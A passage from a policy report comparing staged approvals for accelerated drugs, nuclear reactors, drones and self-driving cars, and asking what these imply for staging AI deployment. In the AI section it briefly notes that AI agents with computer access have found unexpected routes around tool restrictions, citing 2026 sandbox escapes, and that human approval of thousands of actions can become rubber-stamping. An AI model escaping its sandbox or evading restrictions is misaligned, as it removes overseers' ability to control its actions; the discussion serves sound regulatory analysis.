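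FDORA replaced the full hearing that had slowed the Makena case. The FDA must now give the company notice, an explanation, and the chance to meet with officials and appeal in writing. It must also invite public comment, and consult an advisory committee if the company asks and none has yet considered the matter. Pepaxto was the first product the agency removed this way. In the FDA's *Accelerated Approval Council Activities Report CY 2024*, a council of senior officials judged the new procedure an improvement, mainly because it used less staff time. Richard Pazdur, then head of the agency's cancer centre, still called the Pepaxto withdrawal "arduous".

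It is unclear from the table how much time the reform saves. Pepaxto took seven months from proposed withdrawal to decision, while under the old rules Makena took thirty and Avastin only eleven. The FDA also waited about two years after Pepaxto's bad results before proposing withdrawal. FDORA sets no deadline for that step, so the FDA can still delay acting on a failed study.

The reform seemed to allow fines, which might have given companies another reason to hurry. But according to AgencyIQ's *For the first time, FDA explains how it plans to implement*, a later Supreme Court ruling largely removed that threat by limiting the penalties that agencies can impose without going to court. That leaves withdrawing the approval, which is so severe that officials hesitate to do it when a company is merely slow.

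The reform also did little about the initial decision to approve a drug. HHS OIG's *How FDA Used Its Accelerated Approval Pathway Raised Concerns*, a follow-up the inspector general published in January 2025, examined 24 drugs and found problems with three: Aduhelm, Makena and eteplirsen, a drug for a muscle-wasting disease. The FDA had approved all three despite doubts among its own reviewers or outside advisers. Aduhelm and Makena later left the market, and eteplirsen's confirmatory trial was delayed, according to Policy & Medicine's *HHS OIG Reviews FDA's Accelerated Approval of Aducanumab* (2025). The inspector general asked the FDA to define which applications must go to the new council. The agency refused but agreed to keep better records of its dealings with companies, according to BioCentury's *HHS OIG highlights flaws in three accelerated approvals* (2025).

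### What patients gained from early access

These failures have to be weighed against the people who would have died waiting. Naci and colleagues tried to measure this for patients on Medicare, the public insurer for Americans aged 65 and over. They estimated that 178,708 patients received cancer drugs under accelerated approvals granted from 2012 to 2020, before the FDA converted them to full approvals or withdrew them. They used trial results to model how much longer these patients lived than they would have on the standard treatment.

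The drugs added 76,164 years of life, at an extra cost to Medicare of $20.1 billion. That is an average of about five months per patient treated, but three approvals, two for lung cancer and one for melanoma, accounted for 68% of the years gained. Only 45% of the patients received a drug for a use in which it was shown to extend life. Another 17%, or 30,374 people, received drugs for uses that were later withdrawn.

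The estimate depends on several assumptions. Naci and colleagues used one commercial insurer's claims to infer who took each drug and for which cancer, and fitted simple curves to median survival times. They also compared early access with access after a confirmatory trial. The true gain could be larger if early sales helped pay for some of those trials or encouraged companies to develop the drugs at all, and smaller if a trial would have finished sooner without the drug on sale, as seems likely for Makena.

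Even so, this is a strong argument against abolishing early approval. Nobody could have been sure in advance which three drugs would provide most of the benefit, so a regulator that always waited for proof would have delayed them along with the drugs that failed.

*Real-World Clinical Oncology Outcomes Associated with the Accelerated Approval Pathway* (To, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) compares patients who took early-approved drugs for solid tumours with patients on existing treatments, and finds better outcomes for most of the early-approved drugs. It suggests that for relatively rare conditions, regulators may need to look beyond randomised trials to confirm a benefit. The lead authors work for Genentech, and comparisons like this can mislead because doctors may give a new drug to patients who are fitter to begin with. Such evidence is useful for monitoring a drug, but if it replaced the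 randomised study, a company could use results from early access to avoid the study that was a condition of that access.

Patient groups don't necessarily want weak conditions either. NORD, an American organisation for people with rare diseases, argued in *FDA's Accelerated Approval Pathway* for keeping the programme and giving the FDA a faster way to withdraw drugs. These aims are fairly compatible, because drugs that extend survival tend to reach full approval sooner. In Tibau and colleagues' data, they took a median of 2.2 years, compared with 3.7 years for the rest.

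### Would an end date work better?

The obvious alternative is expiry. A company that must earn a renewal to stay on the market has a stronger reason to hurry.

The European Union has granted conditional marketing authorisations since 2006. Each lasts one year, and the company must apply for renewal and report on the studies it owes. Regulators revoked or suspended none in the first ten years, although annual renewal makes the system look much stricter than the American one. When the European Medicines Agency reviewed that period, it counted 30 conditional authorisations. Eleven had become full authorisations, 17 were still conditional, and companies had given up two for commercial reasons.

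Translarna, a drug for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, shows how an approval can outlast its end date. The EU authorised it in 2014 and kept renewing it while further trials missed their main goals. In September 2023 the agency's expert committee recommended against another renewal. The company asked for a re-examination, the committee repeated its advice, and the European Commission, which makes the final decision, sent the question back for more work. The authorisation ended in March 2025, 18 months after the first negative recommendation, because under EU rules it stays valid while a renewal application is pending. Letting the authorisation expire therefore became much like withdrawing it, since officials had to refuse renewal while families pleaded for the drug.

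Japan sets a longer deadline. Since 2014 it has granted conditional approvals of up to seven years to regenerative products, such as treatments made from living cells. To get one, a company has to show that its product is safe enough and likely to work. It must then apply for full approval before the term ends. In 2015 Terumo received a five-year approval for HeartSheet, patches of a patient's own muscle cells for severe heart failure, after a trial with seven patients. Japan extended the term to eight years because recruitment for the follow-up study was slow. In July 2024 government advisers concluded that Terumo hadn't shown that the patches worked, and the company gave up the product. A month earlier AnGes had abandoned its application for full approval of Collategen, a gene therapy for leg ulcers.

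Makena's makers kept it on sale simply by contesting its withdrawal, which neither Japanese company could do. But patients received HeartSheet for almost nine years before it was found to lack good evidence, which is a very long time for a treatment approved on data from seven patients.

Letting approvals expire seems better when a study has stalled, because the company has to come back and explain the delay. It helps much less when the company returns with ambiguous data and the support of grateful patients. For expiry to make a difference, the regulator has to limit extensions and decide what happens during an appeal. It could, for instance, let existing patients stay on the drug but bar new ones.

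The length of the term matters too. China's drug regulator proposed a four-year limit for confirmatory studies in 2023. Tibau and colleagues' figures suggest roughly how such a limit might affect American cancer drugs. At least three-quarters of the converted drugs that extended survival reached full approval within 3.4 years, so a four-year limit would have interrupted at most a quarter of them. Among converted drugs without a proven survival gain, at least a quarter took 5.8 years or more. The limit would therefore have mostly affected the weaker drugs, and companies facing it would probably have run their studies faster.

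That calculation covers only cancer. An adequate trial for a disease with a few hundred patients may take more than four years, and the comparison of China and the United States recommends setting each deadline according to the drug. This is reasonable as long as the regulator sets the deadline at approval and doesn't extend it every time recruitment falls short.

### The FDA in late 2026

The FDA still uses its power to withdraw accelerated approvals. On 30 September 2026, it withdrew Zepzelca's accelerated approval for small cell lung cancer that had worsened during or after chemotherapy, because a confirmatory trial had not shown longer survival (Attobrah, 2026, *FDA Withdraws Zepzelca Approval for Previously Treated Small Cell Lung Cancer*). Zepzelca had been on sale for that use since 2020. It keeps a separate approval as part of a maintenance treatment.

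Five days earlier, Merck and Daiichi Sankyo had announced they were withdrawing an application for accelerated approval of another drug for much the same patients. Choudhury reports in *Merck, Daiichi pull US application for second partnered cancer therapy* that the FDA had found their mid-stage data insufficient. The companies had almost finished enrolling patients in a larger trial, so results may come soon.

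How much evidence a company needs before approval is less settled. In February 2026 the FDA's leaders announced that one main trial, rather than the traditional two, would be the default for approving drugs. Marty Makary, the commissioner at the time, often made policy through journal editorials instead of draft guidance, and he left in May. His temporary successor, Kyle Diamantas, has since backed away from policies issued that way, according to RAPS's *Diamantas backtracks on Makary’s policies issued in journal articles*. The status of the one-trial default is therefore unclear. If it stays in place, more of the evidence will have to come from studies after approval.

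The officials who would enforce the requirement for confirmatory studies keep changing. BioSpace's *CBER, CDER directors work to right the ship* counted at least ten people in the top jobs at the FDA's two main review centres between the start of 2025 and Makary's departure. The agency also lost about 3,500 staff in early 2025. In early December 2026, Diamantas was about to hand over to another acting commissioner, Sara Brenner. Several of the officials who are supposed to act on the result of a confirmatory study that starts this year may well leave before it finishes.

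## How do nuclear regulators license a reactor in steps?

A new nuclear reactor starts at almost no power, and its operator raises the power only after tests at lower levels, whereas a company with accelerated approval can sell its drug to every eligible patient from the first day. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) ties part of its licensing to these power levels. It waives most requirements for emergency planning outside the plant while the reactor runs at up to 5% of full power, because an accident could release far less radioactive material than at full power.

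### From fuel loading to full power

| Stage | What happens | What the operator must show |
|---|---|---|
| Fuel loading | Crews put uranium fuel into the reactor, without a chain reaction | The plant is substantially complete and matches its approved design, with adequate security and on-site emergency plans |
| First criticality | Operators adjust the controls until the chain reaction just sustains itself | The neutron instruments work, and the control rods can stop the reaction with room to spare |
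| Low-power tests | Engineers measure how strongly each rod slows the reaction, how temperature affects it and how it varies across the core | The measurements match the design predictions |
| Rise to full power | Operators pause at several levels, often near 25%, 50%, 75% and 100%, and test events such as a turbine shutdown | The plant behaves as predicted at each level |

Under section 50.57(c) of the NRC's rules (eCFR, *Issuance of operating license*), a company can apply for a low-power licence while opponents are still contesting the full one. The company asks for permission to test the reactor at up to 1% of full power, and for "further operations short of full power operation". Opponents can raise any objection relevant to those activities, and the presiding officer must rule on the disputed points first. The company still bears the burden of proof, but only for this limited operation,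 and the NRC must find reasonable assurance that the operation won't endanger the public.

The 5% level comes from a different rule, section 50.47(d), in eCFR's *Emergency plans*. For a full-power licence, the NRC must be satisfied that people around the plant can be protected, which for the radioactive plume generally means those within about 10 miles. For a licence to run at up to 5% power, it reviews only the on-site plan and a few outside links, such as hospital care for injured workers and communication with state officials. The term "low-power license" appears in neither rule, but according to an NRC appeal ruling, lawyers generally use it for a licence to test at up to 5%.

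Before going above 5% of full power, the operator also has to hold a full emergency exercise with state and local governments. A later NRC rule requires this exercise within the two years before the full-power licence is issued.

### Why 5% is less dangerous

A reactor makes heat by splitting atoms. The fragments, called fission products, are the main danger in an accident because they are radioactive and keep producing "decay heat" after the chain reaction stops. If cooling fails, this heat can melt the fuel and release the fragments.

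A standard approximation for decay heat is

P(t) ≈ 0.062 × P₀ × [t^(−0.2) − (t + T)^(−0.2)],

where P₀ is the power before shutdown, T is how long the reactor ran, and t is the time since shutdown, both in seconds. Take a reactor that makes 3,000 megawatts of heat at full power. Ten hours after a year at full power, it still produces about 17 megawatts. After three weeks at 5%, the figure is about 0.6 megawatts, or roughly 27 times less.

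The amount of radioactive material also falls, though not equally for every substance. NRC's *Emergency Planning and Preparedness Requirements for Nuclear Power Plant Fuel Loading* (1988) estimates that steady operation at 5% power reduces the most harmful fission products about twentyfold compared with full power. A short test reduces the long-lived ones much further. After three weeks at 5%, a reactor holds about 0.3% as much caesium-137 (half-life 30 years) as after a year at full power, but about 4% as much iodine-131 (half-life eight days), which builds up quickly. Critics of the rule were therefore right that dangerous material can accumulate within weeks. The NRC agreed but pointed out that operators would have at least ten hours to prevent a release, even in an unlikely severe accident. In a typical plant, less than 10 gallons of water a minute would then remove the decay heat.

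The NRC also conceded that operators have less experience at this stage and that a new plant may contain more undiscovered defects. Some tests deliberately disable safety systems. The NRC argued that an accident at this stage would be much smaller and slower, which makes up for the higher chance of mistakes.

Commenters raised Chernobyl, whose reactor was running at only about 6% of full power before it exploded in 1986. It had run at full power earlier, so it contained a large stock of fission products. Its design also let a loss of cooling water speed up the chain reaction, and its power rose far above the normal maximum within seconds. The NRC replied that American reactors generally lack this feature, and that where they have it, the effect is too small to cause such a surge. A limit on power is therefore useful only if the reactor can't suddenly exceed it and hasn't already built up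 a large stock of fission products.

The low-power stage has no fixed time limit. The NRC expected plants to run near 5% power for at most a few weeks, since running longer at that level would make no commercial sense. But a company can hold the low-power licence for much longer than the tests take. Travers (1998), in *Agency Policy Regarding Licensee Recapture of Low-Power Testing or Shutdown Time*, describes Grand Gulf in Mississippi, where about 28 months passed between the low-power and full-power licences while the operator and the NRC resolved technical problems. The operator later asked the NRC to add those months to the end of its 40-year licence.

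### The 18-month licence that lasted 22 years

From 1959 to 1971, the Atomic Energy Commission, the NRC's predecessor, gave 15 power reactors provisional operating licences with no such limit on power, for up to 18 months each. According to the NRC's *Safety Evaluation Report related to the full-term operating license for Oyster Creek* (1991), the plants were to run normally while officials compared their performance with predictions and resolved general safety concerns, and then receive full-term licences.

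Oyster Creek, a reactor in New Jersey, received its provisional licence on 9 April 1969. Its owner applied for the full licence in March 1972, and the NRC granted it on 2 July 1991, more than 22 years after the provisional one (NRC, *Issuance of Full-Term Operating License DPR-16*, 1991). In January 1991, four of the 15 reactors given provisional licences still held them, although the last of these licences was issued in 1971.

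eCFR's *Effect of timely renewal application* allowed this. If a company applies at least 30 days before its licence ends, the licence continues until the regulator makes a final decision. This is fair to a company whose regulator is slow, but it also lets the regulator extend a licence indefinitely by not deciding. The European drug Translarna outlasted its term in a similar way, but its company was contesting a negative recommendation, whereas nobody had recommended refusal at Oyster Creek.

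The regulator had created some of its own backlog. In 1970 it changed its rules to stop issuing new provisional licences, but it did not explain how to convert the old ones. Unresolved safety questions that affected many plants then accumulated, and in 1975 the NRC's staff stopped reviewing the conversions.

In 1977 the NRC moved the provisional plants into its Systematic Evaluation Program, a review of older reactors against newer standards. The programme covered 51 plants, according to NRC's *Issue 156*. Staff first identified 137 subjects on which requirements had changed enough to justify another review. They then compared ten plants with the standards of 1975 and found 27 subjects that needed corrective action at one or more plants. An old plant did not have to meet every new standard, but the NRC had to document the differences and explain why it accepted any that remained. NRC's *Final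 Disposition of the Systematic Evaluation Program Lessons-Learned Issues* (1995) reported the final outcome for the 27 subjects, 18 years after the programme began.

In the meantime, the NRC required changes at Oyster Creek after the 1979 Three Mile Island accident, and fined the operator in 1987 over valves that staff had held open improperly. But regulators had also allowed the plant to raise its heat output from 1,600 to 1,930 megawatts within its first three years. The provisional licence therefore limited neither the plant's power nor, in practice, how long it could run. By 1991, refusing the full licence would have meant closing a plant that had supplied electricity for more than two decades.

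### Diablo Canyon, Shoreham and Seabrook

The low-power licence has a better record of giving regulators a chance to stop. On 22 September 1981, the NRC granted one to Pacific Gas and Electric for the first reactor at Diablo Canyon, a plant near an earthquake fault in California. Days later, a company engineer found that designers had used the wrong diagram to calculate how some equipment would shake in an earthquake. The plant's two reactors are partly mirror images, and someone had confused their layouts.

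The NRC suspended the licence on 19 November and required an independent check of the design, which found more errors. The company hadn't loaded any fuel, so the suspension didn't shut down a running reactor. The NRC then restored permission in steps, allowing fuel loading in November 1983, low-power tests in April 1984 and full power that November. The case is a good argument for licensing in stages, although the low-power tests played no part in finding the error.

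The Shoreham nuclear plant on Long Island shows that even a small step can be irreversible. In February 1983, Suffolk County concluded that nobody could safely evacuate the area and refused to take part in emergency planning. The NRC still allowed the Long Island Lighting Company to load fuel in December 1984 and to test the reactor at up to 5% power from July 1985. In a report to Congress that year, the NRC couldn't estimate Shoreham's licensing delay because the litigation was so complex.

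The tests produced about as much energy as the plant would in two days at full power, but they made the reactor and its fuel radioactive. In February 1989 the company agreed to hand the plant to the state for closure. The NRC still issued a full-power licence that April, but nobody ever used it. Removing the radioactive parts took until 1994 and cost roughly $180 million.

The tests could show whether the reactor worked, but not whether people could leave Long Island in time, which was the main obstacle to full approval. Unless the company expected to overcome that obstacle, it was paying to contaminate a plant for information that would not change the decision. During the 1988 rulemaking, critics argued that the NRC shouldn't issue a low-power licence without knowing that a full one would follow. The NRC left this to individual cases instead of addressing it in a general rule. A better rule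 would at least have required the NRC to consider whether the test could resolve any of the remaining objections.

At Seabrook, in New Hampshire, the NRC changed its licensing conditions during a dispute over emergency planning. It allowed fuel loading in October 1986, but Massachusetts, whose border is within 10 miles of the plant, refused to take part in the planning. In 1987 the NRC changed its rules to let a utility submit its own plan if local governments would not cooperate. In 1988 it dropped the requirement to review, before low-power tests, a plant's systems for promptly warning the public. According to an NRC staff paper, the 1988 change arose from the Seabrook case.

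The second change was consistent with the NRC's earlier safety analysis, which gave no clear reason for requiring public warning systems at low power. About two-thirds of the nearly 1,700 comments the commission received were also in favour. But the change removed an obstacle for a particular plant while opponents were relying on that obstacle, which made the rule look negotiable.

Seabrook received its low-power licence in May 1989 and reached criticality on 13 June. Nine days later, during a test at about 3% of full power, a valve malfunctioned and operators failed to shut the reactor down when their instructions required it. Low-power operation is supposed to reveal this kind of mistake, and it happened when the reactor contained little radioactive material and produced little decay heat. The NRC held up further testing while it investigated, and granted the full-power licence in March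 1990.

### Stages in the newer rules

Newer plants can get permission to build and operate in one combined licence. The company must show that it built the plant as approved before it can load fuel. Vogtle 3 in Georgia was the first American reactor to pass this check, as POWER's *Vogtle 3 Gets NRC’s Approval to Begin Operation in Significant Regulatory Milestone* reports. It still went through low-power tests and a gradual rise to full power, but these were conditions of a licence it already had. A combined licence gives investors more certainty but leaves fewer decisions at which the NRC can refuse to go further.

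The NRC's newest licensing framework, Part 53, covers many reactor designs and keeps both the combined licence and the older sequence of construction permit and operating licence. The 5% rule for emergency planning also applies to Part 53 operating licences. Some small reactors may avoid the off-site planning requirement even at full power, if their planning zone for airborne radiation does not extend beyond the site boundary.

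The pace of licensing is changing more than its stages. Executive Order 14300, which President Trump signed in May 2025, directs the NRC to set deadlines of at most 18 months for final decisions on new reactors, according to the NRC. If the NRC misses a deadline, the reactor is not approved by default.

A separate order directed the Energy Department to create a pilot programme for test reactors outside the national laboratories. It set a goal of at least three reactors reaching criticality by 4 July 2026. The department authorises these reactors without an NRC licence. It reviews the safety design first, then the detailed safety analysis and the operator's readiness to start. A company that wants to sell electricity still needs an NRC licence.

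Criticality is an early milestone that a reactor can reach while producing almost no heat, so meeting the programme's goal may reveal very little about how the reactor behaves at useful power. The Energy Department also promotes nuclear energy, so it has a conflict of interest when it judges whether a test can proceed. Congress split up the Atomic Energy Commission in 1974 largely because the agency both promoted and regulated the industry.

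### Does AI have an equivalent of reactor power?

Reducing a reactor's power makes the worst accident smaller. Most proposed limits on AI only make an accident less likely.

A cap on users, for example, suits Larkfield's prescription AI, but it doesn't reduce the number of people who could die if one user of a frontier model built a biological weapon. It also doesn't limit how much the model is used, because one customer can write a program that sends it millions of requests.

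Limiting an AI's tools can make the worst outcome less severe. If Larkfield's AI can draft a renewal but has no connection to the pharmacy, it can't send out the wrong drug, whatever it writes. The company can enforce this limit outside the model, much as a reactor has automatic shutdown systems that don't depend on the operators. But an AI agent with access to a computer may find a route that its developers didn't expect, as the sandbox escapes of 2026 showed. Similarly, at Chernobyl, the reactor's starting power was no guide to its power seconds later. A developer who relies on restricting a model's tools should have to show that the model can't get around the restrictions.

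Autonomy is harder to measure. A regulator could require a person to approve every action, which works well if the AI proposes ten actions a day. If it proposes 10,000, the person may approve them without reading them, and the rule would no longer limit the AI. The regulator would have to measure how often reviewers catch errors planted to test them, as well as check whether someone clicked "approve".

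Computing power seems the closest equivalent to reactor power because engineers can measure it. A regulator could limit the computing power used to train or run a model. More training computation generally produces a more capable model, but better methods let developers reach the same capability with less. A fixed training limit therefore permits increasingly dangerous models over time, whereas a reactor producing 150 megawatts of heat makes about the same quantity of fission products as it would have in 1988.

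A limit on the computation used to run a model restricts how much work it can do. That could contain harms that require a lot of work, such as searching thousands of websites for security flaws. It does much less when one short answer is enough to help an attacker.

Reactor physics also lets engineers use low-power measurements to check their predictions for higher power. They know roughly how the measurements should change as power rises, and they stop if the results don't match. AI researchers can forecast some rare behaviours from smaller tests, as Jones and colleagues did, but nobody has a comparable formula for how harm changes when a model gains a new tool or works for a week without supervision. A regulator can still expand access in stages, but it should require new evidence for each type of access, even if every earlier test went well.

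The NRC also kept the requirements that were still necessary at low power. An operator needs the same security plan for a low-power licence as for full power, because saboteurs could attack at either stage. An AI developer that gives a model to 50 vetted organisations likewise needs full protection against theft of the model's parameters. Someone who steals them can run the model without any of the limits on users, tools or computation.

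## How have drones and self-driving cars earned wider permissions?

Drones and self-driving cars resemble AI products more than reactors do, because companies can make thousands of copies, change the software and use them among people who never agreed to take part. Regulators began by having a person watch the machine, and the hard step was letting the machines operate without that person. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has mostly allowed this for drones through individual exceptions to its rules, while California wrote the steps for self-driving cars into rules that apply to every company.

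### Why a pilot must see the drone

The main American rules for commercial drones date from 2016 and cover aircraft under 55 pounds. Section 107.31 of the Code of Federal Regulations, *Visual line of sight aircraft operation* (2022), requires the pilot or an observer to watch the drone with eyesight "unaided by any device other than corrective lenses". Binoculars and video from the drone's camera don't count. The person watching must know where the drone is and which way it is heading, and look out for other aircraft.

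The drone must also give way to all other aircraft, whose pilots can hardly see it. The FAA's *There's More to VLOS Than Meets the Eye* warns that even helicopter pilots who know about a nearby drone struggle to spot it in time. Most collisions between drones and other aircraft have happened below 500 feet, where drones usually fly.

The rule makes many uses pointless. A drone that carries blood samples between hospitals saves little money if somebody has to follow it along the road.

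### How an operator gets an exception

An operator who wants to fly a drone out of sight can apply for a waiver, which the FAA may grant if it finds that the flights can be safe under the waiver's terms. The applicant has to address the risk that the drone could hit another aircraft or fall on someone.

For the first, the applicant must explain how the drone will detect and avoid aircraft. GAO's *Transforming Aviation* (2026), a report by Congress's audit office, found that most approved waivers rely on receivers for ADS-B, a system through which aircraft broadcast their position. The receivers work over several miles, but only if the other aircraft is broadcasting. Many gliders, balloons, crop dusters and low-flying helicopters don't have to broadcast, and some police and military flights may switch the signal off.

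Private pilots' groups told GAO that a drone should carry a second way to detect other aircraft, such as a camera or microphones. Drone companies replied that the extra equipment makes the drone heavier and so more dangerous in a collision. Both are right, and the better choice depends on how many aircraft in the area fly without broadcasting their position.

The danger to people below depends on the drone's weight and speed and on how many people it flies over. An operator can reduce the danger by flying over fields or fitting a parachute. In 2023 GAO recommended that the FAA explain more clearly how applicants could satisfy its requirements. It is much harder to show that a drone is safe if the regulator hasn't said what evidence it will accept.

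The FAA can't waive section 107.31 for a company that carries other people's goods for payment, so a delivery company needs an air-carrier certificate under Part 135, the rules for small airlines and charter flights. Because those rules assume a crew on board, the company also needs exemptions from the ones a drone can't follow.

FAA's *Implementing Section 927 Waiver Process for Certain Unmanned Aircraft Operations* (2026) sets out the test for an exemption. The applicant must show that the flights would not reduce safety, or would be as safe as they would be under the rule, and that the exemption would benefit the public. The FAA also invites public comment. McNabb's *FAA Makes Significant BVLOS Progress, But Critical Gaps Remain* (2025) summarises an audit of the FAA by the Transportation Department's inspector general. The audit found that the FAA had certified six drone delivery companies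 by mid-2025, and that the average time to get a certificate had fallen from two and a half years to between six and eight months.

### How many exceptions there are

The number of approvals has grown quickly, although nobody publishes a single consistent count.

| Period | Number | What the figure counts |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 1,229 | Approvals of all kinds for flights out of sight |
| 2023 | 26,870 | The same |
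| Up to October 2024 | 190 | Waivers for flights out of sight, covering 134 operators |
| 2024 | 203 | Waivers of section 107.31, as counted by an industry association |
| 2018 to April 2025 | 976 | Waivers for police and emergency drone programmes |
| April 2025 to February 2026 | Over 1,000 | Public safety agencies with a new, faster waiver |

The first three rows come from the inspector general's audit. The fourth comes from *FAA Data Confirms What the Drone Industry Already Knows*, an opinion article in Inside Unmanned Systems by the head of the drone industry's trade association. Its figure for 2024 alone is higher than the inspector general's total up to October of that year, so the two sources must use different counting methods. The article also estimates that the FAA approved 9% of applications for waivers of the small-drone rules in 2023 and 19% in 2024. Most applications still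 failed, which suggests that the FAA was at least demanding something from applicants.

The last two rows concern drones that fly to an emergency ahead of police or fire crews. At the end of 2024, Government Technology reported that police in Fort Wayne, Indiana, had received such a waiver in five weeks, which was unusually fast. The FAA introduced its quicker procedure in April 2025. Police in Noblesville, Indiana, then received theirs in 23 hours and 47 minutes, according to Gardner.

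DroneXL (2026) describes the quick waiver process, in which an agency applies by email using standard checklists instead of writing its own safety case, as it once had to. About 87% of applicants choose to fly below 200 feet or close to rooftops and other obstacles, where they are unlikely to meet a crewed aircraft. The rest may fly up to 400 feet if they have detection equipment that the FAA accepts. The waiver lasts four years and assumes one pilot for each drone.

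### What the FAA learned from the flights

In October 2020 the FAA started BEYOND, a programme in which state, local and tribal governments worked with drone companies. The FAA wanted to move towards "established rules rather than waivers" and to collect data for performance standards. By the end of the programme's first phase in 2024, participants had made 70,563 flights, 48,383 of them beyond the pilot's line of sight, according to Unmanned Airspace's *Inspector General says FAA could improve BVLOS programme goals and data*.

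Most of those flights didn't test what the companies eventually wanted to do, which was to fly drones out of the pilot's sight without visual observers, the people who stand along the route and watch the sky. Removing the observers would save most of the money. Of the more than 44,000 out-of-sight BEYOND flights that the inspector general examined, fewer than 763, or about 2%, had no observer, according to FAA data. Even if none of those had gone wrong, the 3/*n* bound would allow a failure in roughly one flight in 250.

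Even the 2% figure is doubtful, because one operator told the inspector general that it had flown without observers on flights the FAA had recorded as having them. The FAA had also assigned several operators to the wrong programme. Two participants accounted for 95% of the flights beyond the pilot's sight, so the data covered few kinds of terrain and equipment. Together, the participants reached only one of the programme's six operational targets, partly because some targets didn't suit the flights they had planned.

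The Department of Transportation says that BEYOND's data informed the FAA's planned general rule. Unmanned Airspace reports that the inspector general found the FAA was not using comprehensive data to write the rule, and recommended that the agency put the records from all its programmes into one searchable database. Both accounts can be true if officials drew on particular flights without analysing the whole record.

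The clearest example of useful evidence is a trial in North Texas. In July 2024 the FAA for the first time allowed several companies to fly drones beyond their operators' sight in the same airspace. The companies shared flight plans through common software to keep their drones apart. According to GAO, the FAA relied on this trial when it concluded in a later proposed rule that companies could run much of such a system themselves. The trial could test this because the companies were operating the arrangement that the rule would permit and had all agreed to one technical standard.

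### From exceptions to Part 108

In August 2025 the FAA proposed Part 108, a general rule for flying drones beyond the operator's sight. It would cover drones of up to 1,320 pounds flying no higher than 400 feet (Roberson, Inman and Yepez, 2025, *Drone Beyond Line of Sight Proposed Rule*).

The proposal has two levels of permission. An operating permit would cover smaller operations of the kinds the FAA had already approved one at a time, such as parcel delivery, crop spraying and surveying. A delivery company could fly up to 100 drones under a permit, and a surveying company up to 25. A company with a larger fleet or riskier flights would need an operating certificate, which would involve a closer FAA review of how the company trains staff and manages safety.

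The proposal also sorts land by population density and restricts flights more where more people live. It bans flights over open-air gatherings, according to PRIA's *FAA Considers Letting Drones Fly Beyond Their Operators’ Sight*. These rules would replace much of the argument about ground risk that each applicant now has to make separately.

The hardest dispute is over right of way. Drones must currently yield to all other aircraft. Under the proposal, a crewed aircraft that doesn't broadcast its position would have to yield to drones in many places. The exceptions include aircraft landing at or leaving airports, and those flying in busy controlled airspace or over the most densely populated areas (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*).

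The proposal would move part of the burden of safety from drone companies to pilots who already use the airspace. At present a drone company has to show that its drones can avoid a glider that isn't broadcasting its position. Under the proposal, the glider's pilot would have to avoid the drone, even though he can barely see it. An industry advisory committee recommended something similar in 2022, and the FAA told GAO that the committee had not accounted for aircraft that can't broadcast or are allowed not to.

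The FAA's answer is a cheap portable beacon for crewed aircraft. This could be good value, since a beacon would make an aircraft visible to every drone nearby, whereas cameras have to be installed on each drone. But the FAA set standards for an earlier low-cost beacon, and no manufacturer made it. The new right-of-way rule should wait until pilots can buy the device.

Congress told the FAA to publish its proposal by September 2024, but the FAA was almost a year late. It then reopened the public comment period to ask about beacons and right of way, and missed a presidential deadline of 1 February 2026 for the final rule, as DroneXL (2026) reports. The final rule went to the White House for review on 10 July and was still there on 3 December 2026, four days before Congress's deadline for the final rule.

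### When a waiver replaces the rule

Waivers suit new kinds of flight because the FAA can set narrow conditions, watch what happens and change the conditions for the next applicant. They are less useful once the FAA has seen many identical applications and already knows which conditions it will impose.

The FAA has issued the quick waiver for police and fire departments in a thousand separate letters, so it is in effect a general rule. It is a big improvement for applicants, and most of them chose low flights, which are probably among the safest. But unlike a proposed rule, a standard waiver doesn't go through public comment. The FAA also collects less evidence under the quick waiver. It requires monthly flight reports as a condition of approval for other advanced flights, but according to DroneXL, agencies with the quick waiver don't have to report routine activity, although they must still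 report incidents. The FAA will therefore know about crashes but not the number of flights, so it can't calculate an accident rate from these reports. Such a rate would be useful for deciding on renewals when the first of these waivers expire in 2029.

When the FAA grants a police department a drone waiver, it considers only whether the flights are safe. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, is more worried about surveillance, since a police drone can film back gardens that a patrol officer never sees. EFF wants residents to have a say before their police acquire a drone. A city that treats the waiver as approval of the whole programme is wrongly assuming that the FAA reviewed surveillance too.

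Congress has meanwhile made exceptions easier to grant. Section 927 of a 2024 law lets the FAA waive a rule for drones even if the rule doesn't allow waivers. Under FAA guidance, these waivers must pass the same safety test as exemptions but don't require public comment or evidence of a public benefit. The FAA prefers them for tests that affect few people and for new technology whose permissions may need frequent changes. In November 2026, for example, it let the company Skyways fly from the Louisiana coast to an oil platform and inspect a pipeline route on the way (RTTNews, *FAA Authorizes Long-Range Drone Operations Over Gulf Of America*, 2026). That is a sensible use of a waiver because the flight is unusual and passes over few people. If hundreds of companies later receive the same waiver, the FAA will have repeated its earlier mistake.

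### California's three permits

California was the first to write down its stages of permission for self-driving cars. Its Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) has required permits to test the cars since 2014, and in 2018 it added two more permits for cars with nobody at the wheel.

| Permit | Who is in control | What the company must provide |
|---|---|---|
| Testing with a driver | A trained employee sits at the wheel, ready to take over | $5 million of insurance or equivalent, driver training and earlier tests under controlled conditions |
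| Driverless testing | Nobody is at the wheel, and staff monitor the car remotely | A communication link, a plan for dealing with police and firefighters, and notice to local authorities |
| Deployment | The software drives members of the public | A description of where and when the car can drive, test results, and a statement that the company considers it safe for public roads |

A company that wants to carry paying passengers also needs permission from the California Public Utilities Commission.

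The company runs the tests, and the DMV reviews what the company submits. The burden of proof therefore formally lies with the developer, but the 2018 rules didn't set a crash rate that a car had to beat. The rules also let a company describe the conditions in which its car can drive, such as certain streets, speeds and weather, and apply to widen them later.

Cruise, which General Motors controlled, moved through these stages in San Francisco. It received its driverless testing permit in October 2020. A year later it received a deployment permit for certain streets only, between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m., at up to 30 miles an hour and not in heavy rain or fog. In 2022 the Utilities Commission let it charge for driverless rides at night with up to 30 cars. On 10 August 2023 the commission allowed paid rides at any hour across the city, despite complaints from the fire department that driverless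 cars kept getting in its way. Eight days later, after a Cruise car collided with a fire engine, the DMV asked the company to halve its fleet during the agency's investigation, and Cruise agreed.

### How Cruise lost its permits

On the night of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman who was crossing the road and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car braked but hit her and stopped on top of her. Its software misclassified the crash as a side impact, so the car pulled over, as it was designed to do after a minor collision, and dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7 miles an hour. The other driver fled, and the woman survived with serious injuries.

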